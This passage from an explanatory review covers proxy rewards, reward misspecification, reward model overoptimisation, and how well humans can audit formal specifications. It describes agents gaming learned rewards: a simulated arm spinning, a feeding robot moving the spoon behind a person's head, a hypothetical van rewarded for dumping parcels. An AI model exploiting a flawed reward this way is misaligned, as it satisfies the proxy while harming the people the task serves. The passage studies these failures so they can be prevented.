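Lowering the baseline term has little effect on the message's length, because the length depends on the term's logarithm, but lowering attainability by a factor of a thousand makes the message a thousand times longer.

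The argument that real values are far smaller uses the example of another coding agent, which maintains a company's software. An outcome here is a whole history of future prompts, data and logs, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable, so the plan would have to list "perhaps millions or billions" of them, and millions of terabytes would be prohibitive.

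These figures are guesses, and the terabytes seem to measure the wrong thing. According to the paper's own analysis, the divergence grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome, which depends on what share of outcomes is safe. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, and the designers and the agent share a numbered list of outcomes, identifying a safe one takes about 6.6 bits, however many terabytes it would take to describe it in full. For the divergence to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

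The safe share might be that small if an agent could fill the logs with anything at all, because almost every possible terabyte of logs is meaningless noise. In that case, though, the designers could rule out nearly all the bad outcomes by saying that noise is bad, as long as the agent can generalise from that.

### Outcomes that resemble each other

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, which rules out generalisation. An agent that learns it is bad for the van to hit a pedestrian on Monday learns nothing about whether it is bad on Tuesday. Nobody's values work this way, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

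Their Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are still independent. The bound has the same form, but $p_{\text{att}}$ is now the probability that the agent can reach *some* outcome in the most attainable group. The multiplier is therefore the number of safe groups that the contingency plan needs, which can be much smaller than the number of outcomes.

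Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes won't greatly reduce the information required in practice. They say similar outcomes should be about equally attainable in a world without randomness, and they consider the extreme case in which either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. A group is then exactly as attainable as each of its members, so grouping doesn't help.

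That seems wrong for many ordinary groups. For example, a safe and punctual delivery might have 1,000 versions, each requiring different weather and traffic, with each day's conditions allowing exactly one. Each version is attainable with a probability of one in 1,000, but the van can always achieve one of them, so the group's attainability is 1. The multiplier falls from 1,000 to 1. In the extreme case that Marklund and colleagues consider, a day would have to allow either all 1,000 versions or none.

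A low bound still doesn't show that a short message is enough. Real values don't divide neatly into known groups. A very capable agent might also find outcomes unlike any the designers had in mind, and generalisation is least reliable for those outcomes.

### What a pretrained model already contains

The designers can also build on the great deal that a language model has already learned from text about what people want. A short written principle such as "avoid harm" relies on this knowledge. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much more information a model needs for a task. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model's weights. The program's length includes its code and any data or extra weights it contains, but not the model's own weights.

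They found that a program of 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some tasks, and that a few kilobytes were often enough. Reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but far shorter programs were enough after further training. These sizes are upper bounds, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general.

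This is consistent with Marklund and colleagues' theorem. The pretraining text contains information about human values, so if the proxy relies on that text, it counts as part of the message. But other people have already written the text, which leaves the designers much less to supply.

How much smaller is unclear. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, none of which measures how well a model judges which outcomes are good. They also measured average scores on ordinary inputs, whereas an agent that maximises a reward seeks out the cases where the reward is too high. A reward model could correctly score nearly every outcome that people have written about and still give its highest score to a terrible one.

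### Less optimisation, or a later message

Even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' Law*. Their limited agent starts from a distribution $P_0$ over the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the world. It then chooses the distribution $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward under } P) - D(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

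where $D$ measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$ and $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. Suppose that there are two policies with true values of 0.4 and 0.6 and that the agent starts with equal chances of using either, for an average of 0.5. If the proxy scores the better policy one point higher and $\lambda = 0.2$, the agent will use it with probability 0.55, and the average rises to 0.51.

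Theorem 3 states that, for any positive information budget, some proxy and some $\lambda$ give a better result than $V_0$, provided the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. In the proof, the proxy is a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. The noise misleads the agent equally often in both directions, so a slight push towards higher proxy scores helps on average.

Real proxies have less convenient errors. A reward that omits road wear is wrong in the same direction every time the van speeds up. Designers also can't use the theorem to choose $\lambda$ or predict how much they would gain. In practice, developers limit optimisation by penalising a language model for moving away from its pretrained version or by stopping training early, but both methods also limit what the system can achieve.

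Designers could also send part of the message later. Marklund and colleagues propose that designers keep updating the proxy as the agent learns about the world, though they don't prove anything about this. In the toy case, once the bin is open, the designers need to describe only what is in it, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 bits. But the agent has to ask before it acts, and the designers have to be able to judge the outcomes it asks about.

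### Complex values and simple explanations

The idea that values take a lot of information to specify is older than these theorems. In *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia article on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky claims that an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data for it to do the right thing without learning anything more from humans. His example is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which Yudkowsky says nobody could encode in one page of Python. He grants that establishing his claim would require a settled theory of what makes things good.

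This goes further than the claim that an intelligent system can have any goal, since that claim could be true even if good goals were easy to write down. But it doesn't imply that the amount of information is too large to write down. At about 3 kilobytes per page of code, 290 kilobytes is nearly 100 pages, which is far more than Yudkowsky's single page but still manageable.

Language models have reopened the question. The essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether GPT-4's apparent ability to follow directions and respect moral constraints should persuade Yudkowsky and his colleagues that aligning an AI with human values is easier than they thought. GPT-4's behaviour is evidence that a model can absorb many common moral judgements from text, but it is weaker evidence about what people would want after long reflection, or whether those judgements would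 remain reliable under heavy optimisation.

Could an AI instead work out people's values by watching what they do? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation isn't enough. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Suppose that a driver always slows down outside a school. Several explanations fit:

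- She cares about children's safety and plans sensibly.
- She cares about nothing and follows fixed habits.
- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants children to get hurt and is systematically terrible at getting what she wants.

Even an observer who knew what she would do in every situation couldn't tell these apart. Without assumptions about the planner, an AI that tries to serve her could end up with at least half of the largest possible loss, whatever it does.

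Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, which here means preferring the explanation with the shortest description, doesn't solve the problem. A few lines of code can turn any description of the driver's behaviour into the second or third explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so these two are close to the shortest possible. The fourth is the first with a minus sign on both the reward and the planner. If the two signs add two bits and each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, the hostile explanation still gets a quarter of the friendly one's weight.

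They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the strength of every bias. Their evidence is informal. A complicated explanation might still be the shortest way to produce a complicated person's behaviour. The habit explanation would then be slightly longer, but the problem with the minus signs remains either way.

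An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. One is that people's choices usually serve their goals, which takes very few bits to state. Others are harder to settle, such as whether a smoker values smoking or keeps failing to quit, and people's judgements about rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Since people often agree about each other's motives, they must share some of these assumptions, and a language model might learn them from text. But writing is also behaviour, and treating it as a sincere account of what people value is itself a normative assumption.

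## Can including more factors make a learned reward worse?

Including more factors can make a reward learned from people's judgements worse. Because leaving a factor out can do so much harm, designers might prefer to give the reward model everything the van's sensors record and have it learn from the data what matters. Some of the extra factors will then be *distractors*, which correlate with good behaviour in the training data but don't make it good. A system that optimises the learned reward may pursue them.

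### Learning a reward from comparisons

The training data usually consist of comparisons. A person watches two drives, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the returns of the two drives into the probability that the person picks B:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the probability of choosing B over A is 73%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

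Suppose that people prefer smooth drives, but the van happened to make all its smooth drives after dark, with its headlights on. The reward model adds up smoothness and headlight use, each multiplied by a weight. In every pair, the better drive is one unit smoother and also has one more unit of headlight use. The formula then depends only on the sum of the two weights, and all of these fit the data equally well:

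- Weights of 1 and 0 reward smooth driving.
- Weights of 0 and 1 reward headlights and ignore smoothness.
- Weights of −1 and 2 reward headlights and penalise smoothness.

A million more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these, nor would a test on other drives from the same nights. The difference shows up only when the van optimises the reward, perhaps by keeping its headlights on at noon while driving roughly.

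### High accuracy and failed tasks

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

The researchers used each task's true reward to simulate human judgements. They trained an expert policy and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, which produced 324 trajectories of varying quality. They then labelled all 52,326 pairs of trajectories according to the true reward, fitted a reward model to the labels and trained a new policy on that model.

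| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy trained on it a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher).

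The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training trajectories, higher joint speed went with slightly higher reward, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. Spinning produced speeds far higher than any in the training data, so speed outweighed everything else in the reward despite its small weight. The model could correctly rank a folded arm below one that had reached the target, as long as the folded arm wasn't spinning.

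The Feeding robot made a different mistake. Let $d$ be the distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The reward for position should be $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories stayed in front of the face, where $-|d|$ and $-d$ are equal, and the model learned something close to $-d$. When the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward is −10 but the learned reward is about +10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

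To measure the harm from distractors, Tien and colleagues removed them from the Reacher model's inputs a few at a time. The distractors were the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates, which the model didn't need because it already had the distance from the tip to the target. The policy got worse almost linearly as more distractors were left in. Removing them all improved the policy drastically but test accuracy only slightly. The same approach didn't help in Feeding, because the signed distance belongs to a factor that matters.

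Including more factors can make a learned reward worse, but it depends on the factor. Itch Scratching reports that the robot still failed after the researchers tried more data, a larger network and the removal of distractors. Performance rose sharply when they added an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement. The model could in principle have inferred this from positions and forces, but it hadn't.

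### Missing factors, wrong labels and larger networks

Omitting a factor that matters can also make the reward model rely more on distractors. In one Feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe everything relevant. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4% of the time. The reward model had put more weight on the spoon's position and on an irrelevant joint angle. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the omission caused the failures by making the learned reward worse.

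Wrong labels led to worse policies, and test accuracy didn't reveal the problem. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who chose somewhat randomly, who gave less weight to the early part of a trajectory, who skipped pairs when both trajectories were bad, or who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The somewhat random raters mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, yet the resulting policies did far worse than with perfect labels, even though the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high. Adding data with the same share of errors seemed to make the policies even worse.

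Larger networks didn't reliably help either. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the full data set. In Reacher, it rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. The researchers also measured how far two learned rewards were from the true one, where 0 means equivalent. The larger network's reward was closer on the training states (0.210 against 0.233 for the smaller network) but further away on the states the policy visited while optimising (0.707 against 0.598).

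Penalising the policy for leaving the training data didn't fix the problem, and neither did collecting new comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds. These results come from small networks trained from scratch on simulated judgements. A reward model built on a language model starts with some knowledge of what people usually care about, so the effects would probably differ in size.

### More parameters are not more inputs

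Adding parameters doesn't give a reward model any new factors to use, just as a larger network for the van would still receive only the arrival time. A chatbot's reward model always receives the whole text of an answer, so features like length and bullet points are available to a model of any size.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the classic experiment on size. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgements, then optimised a language model against each proxy. One of their methods was best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They found that the true score, meaning the large model's score, followed a simple curve:

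$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from where they started, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given proxy. The true score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$, then falls. If $\beta$ halves and $\alpha$ stays the same, the peak is twice as high and optimisation can go twice as far before the true score starts to fall.

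Both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and larger proxies gave higher true scores. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

Later work mostly agrees that larger models do better, with some exceptions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, when language models were trained directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, smaller ones relied more on simple features such as length. *SoliReward* (2025) reports large gains in judging videos from 1 to 8 billion parameters but little from 8 to 14 billion. The largest model also separated good from bad less clearly on unfamiliar videos, possibly because it had overfitted. *RM-R1* (2025) cites two families of reward models in which versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat versions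 with 20 or 27 billion. Its own models, which write out their reasoning before they judge, kept improving up to 32 billion.

More preference data may improve performance only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the amount of preference data, unless optimisation effort is the limiting factor. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then multiply the gain by only about 1.4. The same curve fitted proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

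Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the most direct recent test of reward model size in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to write short stories that other language models, acting as judges, preferred. A larger model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the stories. Models trained with larger judges generally wrote better-rated stories, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters and the writer only 4 billion.

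But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how well it trained a writer. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, yet writers trained by judges that answered directly reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in ratings. In another experiment, a judge saved partway through training, at 79.2% accuracy, trained a better writer than the finished judge did at 82.3%.

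"Better" here means rated higher by the model trained on Reddit votes. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a writer opened with the same line. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of writer, it chose the story from the writer trained by direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear advantage.

Accuracy misleads partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues weighted each error by how much harm it was expected to do in training. Their measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

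### Compressing what the reward model uses

If extra inputs cause trouble, designers can try to limit how much of the input the reward model uses. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, do this with an *information bottleneck*. Let $X$ be the answers, $Y$ people's choices between them and $S$ an internal summary from which the model must compute its reward. Training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

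The first term is how much the summary reveals about people's choices. The second is how much else it records about the answers, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in Gao and colleagues' curve) sets the price of that extra detail. In practice, the method works like this:

1. A language model reads an answer and produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of, say, 128 numbers.
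2. The program draws each number at random from the corresponding normal distribution.
3. A small network turns the 128 numbers into a reward.
4. Training raises the Bradley–Terry probability of people's choices and subtracts $\beta$ times a penalty. For each number, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$.

A number with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every answer incurs no penalty, but it carries no information about the answer. Moving the mean to 2 adds a penalty of 2 units, so the change helps the model only if it improves predictions of people's choices enough to outweigh that penalty.

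In simulations where Miao and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels, the true score eventually fell when they optimised a standard reward model but kept rising when they used InfoRM. They then trained chatbots on real human comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On requests for help, the InfoRM chatbot beat one trained on a standard reward model 54.5% of the time and lost 12.0% of the time. When the standard chatbot was penalised for drifting from its starting point, InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. The InfoRM chatbot's answers were much shorter, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

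A compression bottleneck removes details that don't help to predict the labels, but some distractors help a lot. In the van example, headlights predict people's choices exactly as well as smoothness does, so the bottleneck may keep them. It might even keep them instead of smoothness, since recording whether a light is on takes less information than recording the smoothness of a whole drive. The signed distance in Feeding could survive for a similar reason.

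### Could compression remove a rare safety factor?

Penalising a reward model for the information it keeps could, at least in principle, make it ignore a rare but serious harm. Suppose that a harm such as a dangerous drug dose decides one comparison in 1,000, and that a model which ignored it would have to guess in those cases. Recognising the harm perfectly would improve the log-probability of each such choice by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, or 0.00069 per comparison on average. Recording whether each of the two answers contains the harm takes at least 0.0086 nats of information per comparison. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best for Miao and colleagues on harmful requests, the penalty for that information is at least 0.00086, so the model scores better by ignoring the harm.

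If the harm decided one comparison in 100, the gain from recording it would be 0.0069 and the penalty at least 0.0063, so the gain could slightly exceed the penalty. The severity of the harm doesn't affect this calculation, because a comparison shows only which answer is better. A standard reward model may also learn rare factors poorly, but it has no such penalty for recording them.

The calculation is pessimistic in some respects. The model might recognise the dose as a case of a broader and much more common category, such as dangerous advice. The gain would also be larger if ignoring the harm made the model confidently wrong rather than unsure.

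The experimental evidence is indirect. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests with four base models. On a set of harmful requests, InfoRM with Qwen2.5-7B won 29.7% of comparisons against a standard reward model with a drift penalty and lost 37.8%. With Llama3-8B, it won 25.1% and lost 27.3%. It won more comparisons than it lost with the other two base models, and also with Qwen2.5-7B once the researchers added a penalty for answers with unusual internal summaries.

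The drift penalty may have preserved the caution the chatbot started with. Harm was also common in these data, since about half of the training prompts were harmful. A direct test would be to add a rare, serious harm to the comparisons and find the value of $\beta$ at which the reward model stops penalising it.

### Training on pairs that differ in one respect

Designers can also change the training data so that causes and distractors no longer always occur together. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does this by adding artificial pairs of answers. In some of these, called *causal* pairs, a language model rewrites an answer so that it changes mainly in one respect that matters, such as accuracy. The reward model learns from these pairs which differences should change the score.

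The *neutral* pairs teach the reward model which features shouldn't affect the reward. The method pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. If only one answer has bullet points, the tie teaches the model that bullet points add no reward when the content is irrelevant.

In the van example, one pair of each kind is enough to find the weights. Two drives with the same headlights but different smoothness show that smoothness has a weight of 1. Two equally smooth drives with different headlights, labelled a tie, show that headlights have a weight of 0. Real text is harder to control, because a rewrite that makes an answer more accurate may also make it longer. The neutral pairs are partly there to correct for this.

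This approach could also help with rare harms. If the designers know about the drug dose, they can generate contrasting pairs until the harm is common enough in the data to survive compression. But if one of the two off-topic answers in a neutral pair contains a dangerous dose, the tie label trains the reward model to treat the dose as irrelevant. The designers would have to filter out such pairs, which again requires them to know what to look for.

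## Can people check a reward or a formal specification by reading it?

People often fail to notice that a short formal rule is unsafe, even when they know the notation. Designers often keep a reward or a safety specification short so that other people can check it, but researchers have rarely tested whether they can. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent. They found 25 that claimed people could understand specifications written in it. In all 25, only the authors interpreted the specifications their work produced.

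### A rule with a loophole

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what happens over time. Siu and colleagues used signal temporal logic, which applies to measured quantities such as speed and position. In this notation, $G_{[0,60]}$ means "at every moment in the next 60 minutes" and $F_{[0,60]}$ means "at some moment in the next 60 minutes". The van's designers might write:

$$G_{[0,60]}(\text{speed} \le 30) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,60]}(\text{at customer}) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,60]}(\text{at depot})$$

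This looks like a rule for delivering a parcel and coming back without speeding. But the van starts at the depot, so it satisfies the last condition at minute zero and can stay at the customer's house for good. To require a return trip, the designers have to put one operator inside another:

$$F_{[0,60]}\big(\text{at customer} \wedge F_{[0,60]}(\text{at depot})\big)$$

Someone can understand every symbol in the first rule and still miss the loophole. To find it, they have to look for a drive that obeys the rule but does the wrong thing.

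### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to do this kind of search. Each participant saw a grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes some red opponents that never moved. A formula restricted the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to avoid the red agents, reach the flag and bring it home. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
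- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

Each person judged 30 specifications drawn at random from 60, after instructions and practice questions with feedback. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%, but approving every specification without reading it would average 50%, because half of the 60 were valid.

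Participants tended to approve specifications. They were right significantly more often than wrong when the specification was valid, but wrong significantly more often than right when it allowed blue to lose, and the second effect was larger. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This is the worst kind of mistake for an auditor because it means approving unsafe specifications.

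Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English text, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar notation wasn't the only source of difficulty.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28. The 13 who knew the field well were also very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between their right and wrong answers. The other 49 were only slightly more confident when they were right. Asking people in either group how sure they were would therefore have been very little help in deciding which approvals to trust.

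### What this says about short specifications

A specification's length and depth of nesting did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. Length may still matter, because the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols and 2 to 4 levels of nesting, which Siu and colleagues describe as simple compared with the rules that all but the simplest mobile robots need. Accuracy also fell slightly as length and nesting increased, and they think stronger influences may have hidden the effect. The experiment shows that even a specification this short can be too hard for most readers to judge correctly, but it doesn't measure how much worse they would do with 500 symbols.

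The study also doesn't show how well a trained auditor would do. The "familiar" participants rated their own familiarity, although the researchers lowered some ratings after reading people's explanations. Formal methods courses rarely include much practice in checking specifications by hand, and the task was new to everyone. Participants earned money for correct answers but lost nothing by approving an unsafe rule. People who look for violations professionally, such as quality inspectors, might do much better. The study also didn't test an unreadable specification for comparison, so readability could still be an advantage over a neural network, which gives an auditor nothing to read.

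Siu and colleagues review earlier studies, which tested only people with some training. Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, sometimes fell back on habits from everyday language, such as treating a rule as relevant because it used the same words as the question. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Bollin and a colleague tested students taking a specification course. The students were right 89% of the time about Z's symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

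Greenman and colleagues studied how well people understand linear temporal logic, a relative of signal temporal logic that deals with the order of events. Their participants were students on a logic course and researchers who already knew the notation. Some misunderstood the operators for "finally" and "until", and some left out operators or added them by accident. They made many mistakes when they translated English into formulas but tended to do well when they translated formulas into English.

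Greenman and colleagues also gave participants a formula and a sequence of events, and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except one, which involved sequences that broke the formula. This exception fits the same bias towards approving. The two studies differ in several ways, including the participants' training and the number of possible answers. Still, judging one behaviour ought to be easier than judging every behaviour a formula allows, and several of the methods below rely on this.

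### Choosing a reward by reading it

A reward function is often shorter than a specification, but its consequences can be just as hard to foresee. Engineers usually write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust its weights by trial and error. This is slow and can produce a reward that works only with one training algorithm or one version of the environment. Booth and colleagues (2023) found that experienced practitioners struggled to design good rewards for a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, even with as few as four weights to set.

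Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used a version of the same world to test whether practitioners could at least recognise the better of two rewards. The world is a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Its goal is to spend as much time as possible not hungry. The reward depends on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty.

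Eleven practitioners read the rules, played the game and studied 12 example runs ranked from best to worst, supposedly by a domain expert. They then chose which reward in each pair would train better agents. With only the rewards and the ranked examples, they were right 65% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Six did no better than chance, and three made no mistakes. Taking longer didn't seem to help, since six people spent more time on these choices than on those they made with extra help, and still did worse.

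The extra help was a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares the order in which a person ranks some behaviours with the order in which the reward ranks them. If there are no ties, it is

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two orders agree and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. The score runs from −1 to 1. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten then averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two orders agree on five of the six pairs, and the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

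With this score in front of them, the practitioners chose the better reward 93% of the time. A chart of the two rankings raised this to 95%. They also found the task much less demanding. The researchers generated the ranking from the same measure of success they later used to grade the trained agents, not from a real expert's judgments, so it had none of the mistakes or inconsistencies of a human ranking.

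In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to design a reward instead of choosing one. They had to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

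Agents trained on the six rewards designed with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five. The researchers report the difference as statistically significant, but it rests on very few people. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which in a group that small means one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four hardly ever did. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, so the researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly.

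A high coefficient is weak evidence of safety, because it counts every pair equally. If the van's designers rank 12 drives, there are 66 pairs. A reward that wrongly ranks a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying parked, but orders every other pair correctly, scores $(65-1)/66 \approx 0.97$. The designers would do better to look at which pairs are wrong, as the chart in the first study allowed. Muslimani and colleagues also recommend a varied set of examples, because examples from only one kind of situation can miss errors in others. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 runs closely tracked those from 1,200, but a town has many more kinds of situation than a grid of 16 squares, so 12 drives may be too few for the van.

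### Looking inside a learned reward

A reward model has no formula that an auditor could read, but auditors can use other methods, such as *saliency maps*, to find out which parts of its input it uses. A saliency map shows how much the reward would change if each part of the input changed slightly. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applies this method to a reward model for a task in which an agent has to reach a goal block in one of two corners of a grid. The correct reward is 1 when the agent moves onto the block and 0 otherwise. The reward model was a neural network trained on examples of correct rewards, so its errors didn't come from careless human raters.

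The network should compare the pictures before and after a move to tell whether the agent has just covered the goal block. The saliency map showed that the network mostly ignored the first picture. The researchers therefore guessed that it had instead learned to output 1 whenever no goal block is visible. Both rules give the same output in training, because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

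The researchers tested this guess with images they made by hand. When they removed the block, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second block and the agent reached one of the two, it gave a reward close to 0. A delivery company could get a similar result by training a network on drives in which the van is empty only after it has delivered every parcel. The network might learn to reward an empty van, and would then also reward dumping the parcels undelivered.

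The same method showed that the reward learned for the Atari game Seaquest depended mostly on the score on the screen, a distractor like those described in the last section. The reward learned for Breakout depended on the position of the ball, probably because Breakout's displayed score changes one step too late to be useful.

But finding a wrong rule doesn't show that it will do any harm. In a new grid with two goal blocks, the network gave about 0 for reaching a block and slightly negative rewards everywhere else. Agents trained on these wrong rewards did almost as well as agents trained on the correct ones, because reaching a block still earned the most reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same network would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made the goal blocks disappear. They also warn that their methods could give "a false sense of security", since a saliency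 map may miss a real problem.

### When a strange reward is harmless

An auditor can also raise a false alarm, because two rewards that look very different can lead to the same behaviour. Engineers often add hints to a reward to speed up training. If $\Phi(s)$ is any number that depends only on the state, they can add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes each step's reward count for a bit less than the one before. This is called *potential shaping*.

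Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that $\Phi$ is minus the van's distance from the customer, measured in streets. A van parked 10 streets away gets $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ extra point at every step, while one parked one street away gets only 0.1. The discounted points for staying parked 10 streets away add up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, and a van that drives straight to the customer from there also collects exactly 10. After discounting, each step's $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the next step's $-\Phi(s)$, leaving only a constant that depends on where the van started. The hint therefore can't change which policy is best, even though anyone reading the reward would conclude that it favors staying far from the customer.

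Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use this fact to make rewards easier to read. Their program searches for the shaping term that makes the reward as simple as possible, then plots the result. They tried two measures of simplicity, one that favours rewards close to zero almost everywhere and one that favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The program needs only the reward's outputs, so it works on any kind of reward model.

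The tests used a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The first tests disguised this reward by adding shaping terms, including random ones, and the program recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards learned from comparisons stayed noisy even after simplification, and those learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. If no shaping term can remove the noise, the reward model has probably learned real errors, not just a complicated version of the true reward.

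The researchers judged for themselves that these plots are easier to understand, and didn't test them on other people. A cleaner plot might not lead to better audits, since participants in the capture-the-flag experiment preferred English text but did no better with it. Shaping can also make training easier or harder, so an agent trained on the original reward might behave differently from one trained on the simplified version, even though the best policy is the same for both.

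### Stress tests for reward models

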